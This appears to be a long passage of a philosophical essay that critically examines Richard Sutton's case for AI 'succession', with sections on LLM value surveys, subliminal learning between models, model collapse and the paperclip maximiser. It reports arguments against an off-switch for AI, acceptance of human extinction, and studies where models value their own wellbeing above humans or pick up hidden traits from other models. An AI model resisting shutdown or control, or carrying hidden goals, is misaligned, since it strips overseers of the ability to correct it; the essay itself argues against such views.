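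Sutton's first premise, that people disagree about how to run the world, is true, but his conclusion needs a stronger one. People can disagree about that and still agree not to do one particular thing. Governments with very little in common signed the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to stop, because it's far more profitable and has no cheap substitute, and a treaty might only delay it. Still, whether countries could stop it is an open political question. Sutton opposes pauses and limits on computing power, the measures that could prove him wrong, so his forecast that nobody will cooperate to prevent succession deserves less trust.

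Sutton has also accepted that people's decisions matter. Rifat reports that the Toronto speakers agreed that technology can seem to advance inevitably, but that history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can have large effects. Public anger might cause a downturn. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told a conference of AI researchers that the political backlash will grow if they "simply roll over" and let AI take much of their work instead of setting clear boundaries. He was talking about jobs, and a backlash against losing control of the planet would presumably be bigger.

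The middle steps are easier to grant, since they require only that researchers succeed eventually. In 2025 Sutton put the chance of human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, so he allows for a long wait. There's also little reason to expect progress to stop at the human level. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, and its successor AlphaZero then beat AlphaGo. Researchers might, however, build superintelligence without understanding it. The forecast would still hold, since such a machine could take over just as easily, but this becomes a problem for Sutton's later idea that we will have designed our successors.

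Sutton's argument depends most on its fourth step. Humans dominate chimpanzees, and intelligence is surely a large part of the reason. Among humans the connection is much looser. The cleverest people in a country rarely run it, because power also comes from wealth, armies, inheritance and other people's loyalty. Sutton could reply that differences between humans are tiny compared with the gap between humans and the machines he has in mind. That's probably right, but even a vastly more intelligent machine needn't want power for itself. AlphaZero plays chess better than any living person, but it has no property because its goal doesn't require any.

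Sutton accepts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. On that definition, a more intelligent system is better at achieving its goals, whatever they are, so we can't tell who will gain power until we know the goals. An AI that reliably did what its owners wanted would make the owners powerful. An AI with open-ended goals of its own would have reasons to collect resources for itself. In Toronto, Sutton argued that we needn't assume that letting AIs set their own goals would be catastrophic. If people do let them, his fourth step is much more likely to come true.

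Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, disputed the link between intelligence and dominance at the same session. He said there were virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said that he wanted to develop approaches that avoid dominance. Agüera y Arcas may be right if he meant only deliberate extermination, but Polynesian settlers in New Zealand hunted the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, to extinction within a couple of centuries, and humans have wiped out many other species without intending to.

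Sutton's conclusion also covers very different futures. If everyone alive today became more intelligent with the help of implants and stayed in charge, "succession to AI-enabled, augmented humans" would have happened, and most people who worry about succession would be relieved. His forecast would also be correct if a small group augmented itself and ruled the rest, or if the world contained newly built AI and no humans. This breadth makes the conclusion easier to establish, but it also means that someone can accept the conclusion without accepting AIs as heirs.

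Sutton doesn't claim that inevitability makes succession good. He told Patel that there could be good and bad outcomes, and that he was trying to be realistic and ask how we should feel. Elsewhere he goes more directly from predicting succession to welcoming it. According to the blogger galtay's notes on another 2025 keynote, he started from the view that superintelligent agents are coming and will be good for the world. In the abstract of a talk called *The future of AI*, he suggests seeing AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step", and says that we should then embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. But inevitability isn't a reason to welcome something. Everyone dies eventually, but when and how they die still matters, and the fact that a victim would have died someday doesn't excuse murder. If succession is coming and could go well or badly, the sensible response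 is to work hard on making it go well, and to delay it for as long as that takes.

### Dust, stars, life and design

Sutton welcomes succession partly because humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a triumph for that project. Understanding the mind would be one of the projects that Robert Adams says make up the future of humanity, so people have reason to be glad about AI as an achievement. But we would have achieved it as soon as the machine worked, whoever held power afterwards.

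He then asked Patel to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". From there he sees four great stages:

1. Dust, which ends with stars.
2. Stars, which make planets.
3. Life, which arises on planets and spreads by replication.
4. Designed entities, which humans are now beginning to make.

Sutton calls plants, animals and people "replicators", meaning that they can make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. People can have children, for example, without really knowing how the children's intelligence works. Designed things are different because their makers understand them, and can therefore change them in more ways and at different speeds. Sutton thinks that in future AIs may design other AIs, with no replication at all, and that humans should be proud of having begun this.

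The earlier stages in Sutton's sequence didn't end when later ones began. The Sun went on shining after the planets formed, and life on Earth still depends on it. If the fourth stage follows the pattern, designed minds will appear alongside living things, and nothing in the sequence implies that living things should make way. The sequence also doesn't show that each stage is better than the last. The change from dust to stars was enormous, but no one existed who could benefit or be harmed.

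Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, earlier used the phrase "the point of view of the universe" for the idea that, considered impartially, one person's good matters no more than another's. Like the objection to speciesism, that principle still gives human interests their full weight. The universe has no preferences, and it can't have given humanity the role of making machines. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, finds it odd to treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while also giving it an important place in the cosmos for being one.

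Sutton's own remarks help to show that the contrast between replication and design is also shaky. Earlier in the same interview, he wondered whether an AI with extra computing power should use it to improve itself or to make a copy, send it off to learn something and then reabsorb it. He told Sequoia Capital that robots will be digital and "easy to copy", so nobody will need to train each one from scratch. An age of AI could easily involve more replication than there has ever been in biology.

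It is also unclear whether the makers would understand these minds. Sutton's best-known essay, "The Bitter Lesson", argues that AI methods that rely on learning and computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. At MIT he said that he wants an agent whose mind "contains nothing specific to the world", and imagined a core architecture of perhaps five pages of code. Engineers could fully understand those five pages and still have little idea what the agent had come to believe after ten years of experience. Parents, even neuroscientists, are in much the same position with their children. If the makers don't understand what they have made, then by Sutton's own definition it belongs much closer to the age of replication than to the age of design.

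### "It's our choice"

After describing the four stages, Sutton asked whether we should consider the designed entities part of humanity. "It's our choice," he said. We could call them our offspring, be proud of them and celebrate their achievements, or say that they aren't us and be horrified. He found this puzzling because people hold their answer so strongly, and asked "how could it be a choice?"

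Some kinship is a matter of choice. Parents who adopt a child choose to become her parents, and from then on she is as much their child as any other. But they adopt her for reasons such as wanting a child or seeing that she needs a home, not because she is already their daughter. Being her parents gives them new reasons only afterwards. If AIs become our offspring only because we decide to regard them that way, their being our offspring can't be what persuades us to accept succession. We would need a reason to make that decision, and someone with a good enough reason to welcome a future of AIs wouldn't have to call them family. Hanson avoids this problem by treating descent as a fact we can't choose, but then he has to explain why anyone should care about it.

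Sutton offers one practical reason to think of AIs as children, which is that it might affect how they turn out. He told IBM in 2025 that we should guide and teach AIs as we do children until they become independent. In his view, AIs raised with trust and cooperation will learn to live with us, but if we treat them as adversaries, we risk building systems with every reason to resist. If he is right, this is a good reason to think of AIs as children, but it rests on a prediction about how AIs respond to treatment, which developers should test before relying on it. It also supports treating AIs decently while they are learning, which a person could accept without wanting them to inherit the Earth.

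The first step of Sutton's argument is that humanity has no unified point of view. If so, humanity can't choose to regard AIs as its offspring. Some people will and others won't, and on Sutton's account those who refuse aren't making a mistake. Someone who chooses to be horrified by AI successors, as Sutton says she may, would still have to live under them because other people chose differently.

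Sutton believes that future AIs will learn from their own experience and not mainly from human data, which makes it harder to justify choosing to see them as our children. Hanson can point to what AIs inherit from humans when he calls them family, but the further Sutton's AIs move away from human knowledge, the less of that inheritance they will have.

### The button

Sutton used the comparison with children differently in an interview with David A. Price, who wrote the Wall Street Journal essay on AI's "cheerful apocalyptics". As quoted by Slashdot, Sutton asked whether parents would want "a button that if they do the wrong thing, you can turn them off". He said that much of the discussion about AI assumes we want to be able to control it.

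No decent parent would want that button, because pressing it would kill their child. Turning off an AI may be very different. If its developers keep a copy, they can restart it exactly as it was, which is more like anaesthesia than execution, and it isn't known whether current systems lose anything even while they are off. The question would be much more serious if an AI had moral status and the shutdown were permanent.

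Parents also manage without a button because their children are small. A two-year-old in a rage can break a plate, but her parents can carry her out of the room, and nobody calls it tyranny when they use cots, car seats and stair gates. By the time she is strong enough to do serious harm, she is subject to laws, and other people can stop her. If she could switch off a city's electricity at two, her parents would love her just as much, and they would very much want a way to stop her. They would object to one that killed her, or that they were free to use for any "wrong thing", however small.

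Price then asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there isn't "anything sacred about human DNA", that most species go extinct, and that we might not always be the most interesting part of the universe. He thought wiping us out would be OK if we were really "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". That condition is demanding, but his point about DNA doesn't answer the usual objection to a massacre, which is that the victims are killed. Killing them would be just as bad if they were made of silicon.

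Price accuses the cheerful apocalyptics of a version of "might makes right". Sutton's question, in Slashdot's paraphrase, of why AI shouldn't be more powerful if it becomes smarter does sound like that. His answer about the best universe is different, because it appeals to a standard that a powerful AI could fail to meet. But it is unclear who would apply that standard. If the AIs decided that we were holding the universe back, the stronger party would be judging its own case, and Price's complaint would be justified.

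### Parents and AI developers

The comparison with parents is more useful if we go through it point by point.

| | Parents | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose a partner, and then take the child they get | Choose the architecture and the rewards, and can discard versions they dislike |
| Training | Raise a child over many years, who arrives with human needs and feelings | Select what the system learns from, often finish in months, and can then make copies |
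| Duties | Must by law feed, protect and educate the child, and may not sell it | Have legal duties to customers and investors, but none to the system |
| Displacement | Are usually old or dead when their children's generation is in charge | Could be in the prime of life when the system is in charge, as could everybody else |

Sutton stresses that AIs are designed, which is where the comparison with children is weakest. He uses children as his example of beings we make without understanding them, and soon after suggests we might call designed beings our offspring. Parents get little blame for a child's temperament because they didn't choose it, but someone who picks a machine's rewards, tests a hundred versions and releases one is responsible for how it behaves, as an engineer is for a bridge. So if AIs are designed, their makers have more control than parents do and less excuse for giving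 it up early.

Sutton's account of how AIs would learn values also has a problem. He told IBM that children absorb compassion, fairness and cooperation when their parents show these values, and that AIs could learn them the same way, without anyone programming them. But he told Patel that imitation isn't a basic way in which animals learn. He said infants wave their arms about and see what happens, and what humans pick up from their elders is a small addition to trial and error. If that's how minds learn, an AI surrounded by kind people will become kind only if kindness gets it rewards. Babies are born wanting affection, but an AI's developers have to make it want such things, so their choice of reward is still a form of programming.

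Sutton is right that children eventually become independent, but they do so gradually, over about eighteen years, and their parents can see how they use each new freedom before allowing the next. Sutton would like to shorten this long period of parental duty, whereas a good analogy would give AIs a long childhood too. When children grow up, they get the same rights as everyone else, including their parents, and can govern their parents only if elected.

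Sutton's hope for a comfortable retirement partly addresses displacement, since retired people are still alive. But retired parents are usually safe because the law protects them, their children love them, and they have savings. If power and resources flowed to the most intelligent, as in Sutton's fourth step, humans would lose the legal protection and the savings. They would have only the AIs' love for them, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

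### Nazis, Bolsheviks and Neanderthals

Patel was willing to count AIs as part of humanity for the sake of argument, but that didn't reassure him. Nazis were human too, he said, and if we thought the next generation would be Nazis, we would be very concerned about handing power over to them. Kinship therefore doesn't settle whether someone should have power. This objection to the lineage argument works even if Hanson is right that AIs are literally our descendants, because the Nazis were also descendants of earlier humans.

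Sutton replied that most of humanity already has no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He added that people's attitude to change depends on how good they think the present is, and he thinks it's "pretty bad". The first remark is accurate, but most people regard their lack of influence over nuclear weapons as a problem to fix, so it would be strange to treat it as a precedent. In response to the second, Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change. A Russian who was fed up with the tsar in the 1900s would still have been wise to ask what kind of change would come. Sutton didn't dispute this, and he agreed that we should try to make the future good.

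He also asked whether Patel was comparing us to the Neanderthals, who he said gave rise to *Homo sapiens*. In fact the Neanderthals were mostly a separate branch of the human family. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, not long after our ancestors spread through Europe, and interbreeding left about 2% Neanderthal DNA in most people with ancestry from outside Africa. By a generous definition we are their descendants, but I doubt that a Neanderthal who foresaw this would have thought things had turned out well.

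Sutton's main answer was that we should avoid entitlement, the thought that "we are here first" and so should always have things our way. He asked how much control one species on one planet ought to have over the future. He thought it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way you want, because other people want different futures and the result is conflict. He thought it better to concentrate on our own goals and families, which we can control.

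There's some wisdom in this, and it would be a good reason for anyone to hesitate before reshaping the galaxy. But building a superintelligence is about the least local goal anyone has ever had. If it's aggressive to impose your preferred future on people who don't want it, then bringing about succession is at least as aggressive as trying to prevent it. And a mother who wants her children to live out their lives on Earth is looking after her family, as Sutton recommends, rather than trying to control the universe.

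His ideal of decentralised cooperation also depends on conditions that succession would remove. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes began his account of why people need to make peace by noting that they are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by cunning or by joining with others. People with different goals cooperate partly because none of them can safely do without the others. In the fourth step of his argument, Sutton predicts that AIs will be able to do without us. He may still be right that they would cooperate, but his main evidence is human politics, and humans can all hurt one another.

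### Teaching values and asking permission

Patel then used the parent analogy to argue for alignment. He said it would be wrong to decide that your son must become president and your daughter chief executive of Intel, but that most people think it right to give children "good robust values", so that if they do end up with power, they use it reasonably. He thought we might take the same attitude to AI.

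"Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Sutton asked. Patel said he didn't think so, but that this doesn't stop us giving children a good education. We can teach them to be honest and to refuse to take part in things that seem harmful without first settling what true morality is. Patel's position seems to me the better one. Sutton's question is a serious one for anyone who wants to fix an AI's values for all time, but parents never have universal agreement, and a parent who waited for it would neglect the child. The child would still pick up values from somewhere, as an AI will from its rewards.

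Sutton largely conceded, summarising the idea as teaching children general principles. He added the condition that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called very important. He still expected children to come up with values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents.

Sutton's condition that change be voluntary is the most attractive part of his position and the hardest to fit with the rest. It excludes the case that Price put to him, because AIs that wipe out humanity give no one a choice. To keep both answers, Sutton would have to say that a universe without us might be better, but that nobody, human or machine, may bring it about by force. The condition also fits badly with the claim that succession is inevitable, because people agree to something voluntarily only if they could have refused.

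Sutton may mean that each person should be free to decide how to live with AI, for instance whether to have an implant. That freedom is worth having, but the fourth step of his argument limits it. A farmer in 1950 was free to keep his horses, but he couldn't make anyone pay the cost of growing wheat with them. By Sutton's reasoning, people who refused augmentation would similarly lose resources and power to those who accepted it, and their children would face the same choice from a weaker position.

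Or he may mean that humanity should agree to the handover together, through votes or a treaty. That would respect the billions of people who have never heard of him. But if humanity could reach a common decision, it could also decide against succession, and the first step of his argument would be false.

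## Language models as heirs of human writing

Sutton leaves it to us whether to call AIs our offspring, but a researcher at one of the major AI companies had a more definite reason to think of them as heirs. Sigal Samuel talked with him over drinks after a New York symposium on AI successors and reported the conversation in Vox in May 2026. He thought it would be okay if humans didn't survive at all, because companies have trained AIs on human text and so, in some sense, the human spirit will live on. "So on the cosmic level," he told her cheerfully, "I'm okay with it."

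Samuel had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, and the reasoning is her summary of a conversation, so he may have a longer version. Even the short version has an advantage over Moravec's reasoning, because researchers can now test what language models have picked up from human culture, while Moravec had to guess what machines would inherit from it.

Libraries might outlast us too, and hardly anyone finds that a comfort, so the survival of the text can't be what consoles him. Unlike a library, a language model can answer questions nobody has asked before and write new books. So his argument needs the model to have acquired something from the people who wrote the text, and "spirit" suggests that this includes what they cared about.

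### What training passes on

Developers first show a model an enormous amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from those before it, and after each prediction an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the right token more likely next time. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, many facts, and how a love letter differs from a letter to the bank. It memorises some passages but mostly learns patterns.

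Training on human writing produces a model that can continue any kind of text, including a racist pamphlet. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. After that, they use feedback from people or other models that compare answers, or from programs that check whether code runs, to make the better-rated answers more likely.

*Value Drifts* (2025) follows Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through the later stages of training and reports that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes a model's values, which later preference training rarely changes. If that's right, the values a model expresses depend heavily on a small set of examples that a company selected. Human writing may supply all the characters a model could adopt, but people at the company choose which one it does adopt.

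Much of humanity is missing from the text language models are trained on. Most people who have ever lived couldn't write, and people who can write don't write down most of what they say. Text can also describe hunger or a toothache, but it doesn't transmit the sensation.

Sutton went further and told Patel that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, but have neither a world model nor any real goal of their own. Patel replied that they have the best world models anyone has built. He added that training had already given some of them the goal of solving hard mathematical problems, and that they had reached gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton's claim looks too strong, since it's hard to solve a new problem by mimicry alone. But Patel's example doesn't help the researcher from the party much, because the model's goal of getting the answer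 right came from rewards its developers set up, and only its mathematics came from human writing.

### Whose values?

If language models carry on the human spirit, their values should resemble those of people in general. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that thousands of Chinese and American people had also answered. In one, respondents rate how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are. Each model answered 20 times in each condition, and the researchers measured how closely its pattern of ratings matched each person's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

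Both groups of models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the questionnaire about justified actions, the average match was about 0.30 higher with Americans, and having a Chinese maker reduced this gap by only about 0.03. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it was a Chinese national, helped only slightly. The second questionnaire gives weaker evidence, because even the average Chinese answers to it resembled those of individual Americans slightly more than those of individual Chinese people.

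The Chinese government requires the country's models to embody socialist values, so it did not intend this result. The most likely cause is that all these companies train on much the same text, a lot of it in English, though the questionnaires can't confirm this. Whatever the cause, the models did not inherit their builders' values. A Chinese engineer who hopes to live on through a model may be helping another society's values survive.

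*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) examines why models match people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. GPT-3.5, now an old model, matched them most closely. Of five themes that might explain the match, four involve views that people often associate with human rights and progressive ideals. So a skewed inheritance needn't be bad, and many people would prefer it to an exact average of human opinion. But someone who defends the models this way is praising them for having good values, and it matters less that those values are human.

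In the largest comparison, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey. They scored the models and the people on ten basic values from a well-known psychological theory, such as power, tradition and benevolence. On these scores, most of the models were farther from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. The models also clustered tightly, and 11 of 21 representative ones varied less in their answers than the people of any country.

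Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have their own narrow core of values, outside the range of human diversity. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because it compares one model with whole populations. A single person who answered the questions thousands of times would also vary less than a country does, and many individuals are far from every national average. The result is evidence against the idea that a model represents humanity as a whole. Human values differ widely from person to person, and if the models' values are all much alike, a world of AIs would lose that variety even if every AI in it was decent.

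Training can also shrink the minority's share. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They built eleven sets of training examples, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and trained three models on them in five ways. When the models answered directly, they exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model would typically side with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions. Models that reasoned before answering stayed much closer to the proportions in the data.

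Some of these leanings were hard to undo. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of examples brought every model back to the middle. But a common method that trains a model to prefer one of two answers needed a clear majority of examples from the opposing group, and some approaches did not restore the balance with any mixture.

### Preferences that nobody intended

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models have consistent preferences at all. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. If a model's choices reflect a consistent ranking, it should be possible to give each outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), such that the probability of choosing *x* over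 *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

where Φ turns the gap between the two averages, measured against the spread, into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal averages give one half, and a large gap gives nearly 0 or 1.

The formula fitted better as models grew more capable. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1% of the time. Models' preferences also became more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because developers train them on overlapping text. *Value Drifts* suggests that fine-tuning also contributes a lot to this similarity.

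Some of the preferences are very unlikely to have been intended. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They inferred these rates from many separate choices, assuming that each doubling of the number of lives adds the same amount of value. Under that assumption, a small difference in how much a model values two groups can become a large ratio. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

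Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those they reveal by what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to models by changing the details of a basic question, for instance by rewording an option that had promised to save 100 people. All the choices in *Utility Engineering* were in effect hypothetical. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the method with seven newer models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back. But the paper argues that these preferences don't motivate a model as a person's preferences would motivate a person.

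*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) raises another doubt by arguing that the setting in which people use a model changes its apparent values. It cites earlier studies in which models' answers to questionnaires shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the format of the reply. People are inconsistent in such ways too, but a bilingual person usually has the same view of euthanasia in French as in English. If a model's answer depends on the language, it's hard to say which answer it inherited.

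Language models seem to have regular preferences, at least when forced to choose, but it's much less clear that they care about anything enough to go out of their way to protect it. The researcher's hope that the human spirit will live on is consoling only if models care about things, and about the right things, which would not include favoring some nationalities over others by ten to one.

### From one model to the next

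If humans disappeared, there would be no new human writing, and later AIs would increasingly learn from earlier ones. This already happens on a small scale. Companies often use a large "teacher" model to write training examples for a smaller "student", a method called distillation.

Liu and colleagues trained models to lean towards one group's opinions, then had these teachers answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering grade-school maths, exam knowledge and pronoun puzzles. They trained three smaller student models on the answers. Although none of the examples involved giving an opinion, students ended up closer to their teacher's side than students of a teacher with the opposite leaning did. This held for all three sets and all three student models, though the strength of the effect varied.

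The best-known experiment of this kind, by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025, was stranger. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe its steps:

1. Tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any reply that contains anything but numbers.
3. Train the student on what remains, without telling it about cats.
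4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student quite often picked cats, an effect called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students with an implanted preference for owls that mentioned them in answers to everyday questions, although neither a human reader nor a model judge could find much trace of owls in the training data. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that handle images, where it grew stronger with more of the teacher's data.

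Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their tests it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves a model's original weights unchanged, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One model, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same introductory instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

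Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree about the shortcut because they found the effect in a small model after adjusting all its weights. They also trained students related to the teacher in different ways. For each pairing, they counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group, whose teachers had no favourite, and measured how much the preference had risen in these successful students.

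| Relation of student to teacher | Runs in which the student beat every comparison student | Median rise in probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo models) | 14% | 2.5 points |

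*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. This is a little like heredity, since closely related AIs pass on traits easily, through data that looks meaningless to us, and distantly related ones pass on much less. Humans can't be parents in this way because we share no weights with any model. We can pass things on only through what we write, say and choose. A love of owls is harmless, and the researchers planted it in these experiments, but a successor's character could come partly from other AIs, through signals that no human reads.

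Nobody has run such a line of models long enough to know where its values would end up. The drift calculation for Hanson's AIs assumed that traits fade, but the amplification that Liu and colleagues measured could strengthen them instead. If each model were trained on the opinions of the one before, a 60–40 split might become 70–30 and then 85–15, to use invented figures, until one view disappeared. A lineage could in this way become more unanimous than the people it came from, though having the models reason before answering might prevent it.

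In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval churches produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Unusual material tends to vanish first, because each model produces it rarely and the next model sees even less of it. Later researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this degradation. A line of AIs could therefore preserve human writing, provided that each new model is also trained on the originals.

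### If AI stops learning from people

Sutton expects AIs to do roughly the opposite. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he says that today's AI learns from human data but that future AI will learn from experience, which will be much more powerful because it can keep acquiring new knowledge. His favourite example is AlphaZero, which had only the rules and played against itself. AlphaGo had started from records of human games, and Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero improved on it by using no human knowledge and learning from experience.

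AlphaZero also found many of the chess openings that human players had worked out over centuries, though it hadn't inherited them. They are good openings, and any strong enough player is likely to find them. So a future AI's resemblance to us may only show that we both faced the same problem, as with Moravec's Exes.

Sutton's AI would get mostly its reward from people, meaning the signal of how well it is doing. He calls the choice of reward arbitrary. For a chess program it is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts, and he would add something for understanding the world better. He thinks that copying what one AI has learned into the next would be "much more important than trying to learn from people". Human writing would then matter at most to the first AI.

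Patel doubted that AI developers need to start from scratch and suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that this doesn't have to fail, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it and lose to those who don't. So far most companies have taken Patel's approach, training models on text first and then with rewards.

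If Sutton is right, the next kind of AI won't have the inheritance that consoles the researcher at the party. If Patel is right, AI will still start from human writing but learn everything else from other sources. That needn't break its connection with humanity, since people also learn most of what they know after leaving home and are still their parents' children. But unlike a child, an AI isn't born with human needs, so the connection would depend more on what it had learned from us and on whether it kept that learning.

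Sutton also worries that when an AI sends out copies to learn things and then reabsorbs them, the data they bring back could carry viruses or hidden goals that "warp you and change you". The lists of numbers that made models favor owls are a mild case of this. An AI that took his advice would be suspicious of anything from outside, including human writing.

### Resemblance and what it can't establish

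Even if a language model imitated human writing perfectly, that would not settle whether it had experiences. We normally judge other people to be conscious because they act as we do and are made as we are. A person's cry is good evidence of pain, since people don't usually learn to cry out by copying others. But a language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, which would lead it to write convincingly about grief whether or not it felt any. Its words are therefore much weaker evidence of feeling than the same words from a person, though they don't show that it feels nothing.

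*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests for a similar gap in decision-making. The researchers ran 400 sessions with ChatGPT and a Qwen model, telling them about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which were worth the same although people tended to treat them differently. In one study, the examples gave no evidence of which currency people liked. For instance, the models read that people prefer 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits, which is expected because 28 is more. A model that then favoured Tanas would be copying the appearance of a human preference that the examples did not contain. As the title suggests, the paper treats the human-like biases of models as mimicry.

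Some people may care more about a particular model's character than about text in general. A commenter on the LessWrong post *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* gave "replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 opus" (an Anthropic model from 2024) as an example of a successionism that doesn't try to maximise some quantity. The commenter thought anyone who wanted this was crazy, partly because such a world couldn't sustain itself, but could imagine future people feeling that way about a compassionate and poetic "Claude 17". Compassion would be a good reason to trust a machine and, if it has interests, to treat it kindly, whether or not it learned compassion from human writing. But it wouldn't entitle the machine to take anyone's place.

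The people who wrote the text that language models are trained on did not bequeath it to AI. Companies collected much of it without asking the writers, some of whom were long dead. When those writers discussed the future, they often wrote about their children, and much human writing expresses the wish that people go on living. A machine that had inherited what those writers cared about would want humans to survive, and would not be okay with their extinction even on the cosmic level.

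## Two test cases: a worthless successor and a robot backup for humanity

Humans could also build an AI that cares about nothing that human writers cared about. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, which Nick Bostrom introduced in 2003. Somebody gives a superintelligent AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth, including the people, into paperclips and machines for making more.

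### Alexander's two stories

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, compares this example with a much happier one in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He had been reading about Page's quarrel with Musk and about the effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible and who professed "no affinity for biological humans" on their website. At first he thought they and people like Musk could not be reconciled, but then he found he could imagine stories that would put him on either side.

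In the optimistic story, future AIs are a lot like humans but smarter, with hopes and dreams we could recognise. They live peacefully with humans for a while, and some humans and AIs merge. Eventually the AIs and the merged people settle the galaxy, while ordinary humans mostly stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because people prefer robot lovers to human ones. The new civilisation remembers its human ancestors fondly. It has political squabbles, monuments to great robots of the past, and art we would follow about as well as a caveman would follow James Joyce's *Ulysses*.

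In the pessimistic story, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone and then converts the rest of the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious. It may have several centres, because signals take so long to cross the galaxy, but they aren't conscious either and aim only to make paperclips. It does no science except to improve its machinery, and it has no art or philosophy. It destroys all records of human history because the atoms in them are useful.

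Humans made the AIs in both stories, so human origin can't explain why one future is so much better than the other. If being made by humans were enough reason to welcome an AI's future as our own, we should welcome the paperclips, and almost nobody thinks we should.

Hanson, who ranks descendants partly by how much they inherit, could answer that the paperclip maximiser is a very poor descendant. But it would know a great deal of human physics and engineering, and it got its goal from a human, along with the idea of a paperclip. Anyone who says that inheritance is too small or of the wrong kind has to say which features an heir needs, and is then judging AIs by their traits. Objecting that the story is far-fetched doesn't help either. Alexander himself expects something between his two stories, but a claim that human origin is *enough* fails if there is one possible case where it isn't.

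A successionist can still say that the paperclips belong to humanity's history because humans caused them. On Bostrom's broad definition of humanity, the paperclip maximiser even counts as a survivor. But neither point gives anyone a reason to be pleased with the outcome.

The stories also differ in how humans disappear, which happens gradually in the optimistic one and by murder in the other. It matters both what the successor is like and how it comes to power. If the AIs of the optimistic story had killed everyone before building their monuments, that would be a terrible crime even though it led to a flourishing civilisation. If humans had all died peacefully of old age before the paperclips began, there would be no crime, but the galaxy would still be wasted.

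### Aliens who share our values

The paperclip maximiser comes from humans and lacks everything we value. The reverse case is a being that has what we value but doesn't come from us. For example, a natural disaster might kill every human, and a thousand years later visitors from another star might settle the empty Earth. These visitors are conscious, love their young, tell jokes, and think cruelty is wrong.

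| | Has the traits we value | Lacks them |
|---|---|---|
| Made by humans | The civilisation in Alexander's optimistic story | The paperclip maximiser |
| Not made by humans | The kind visitors | A paperclip maximiser that aliens built |

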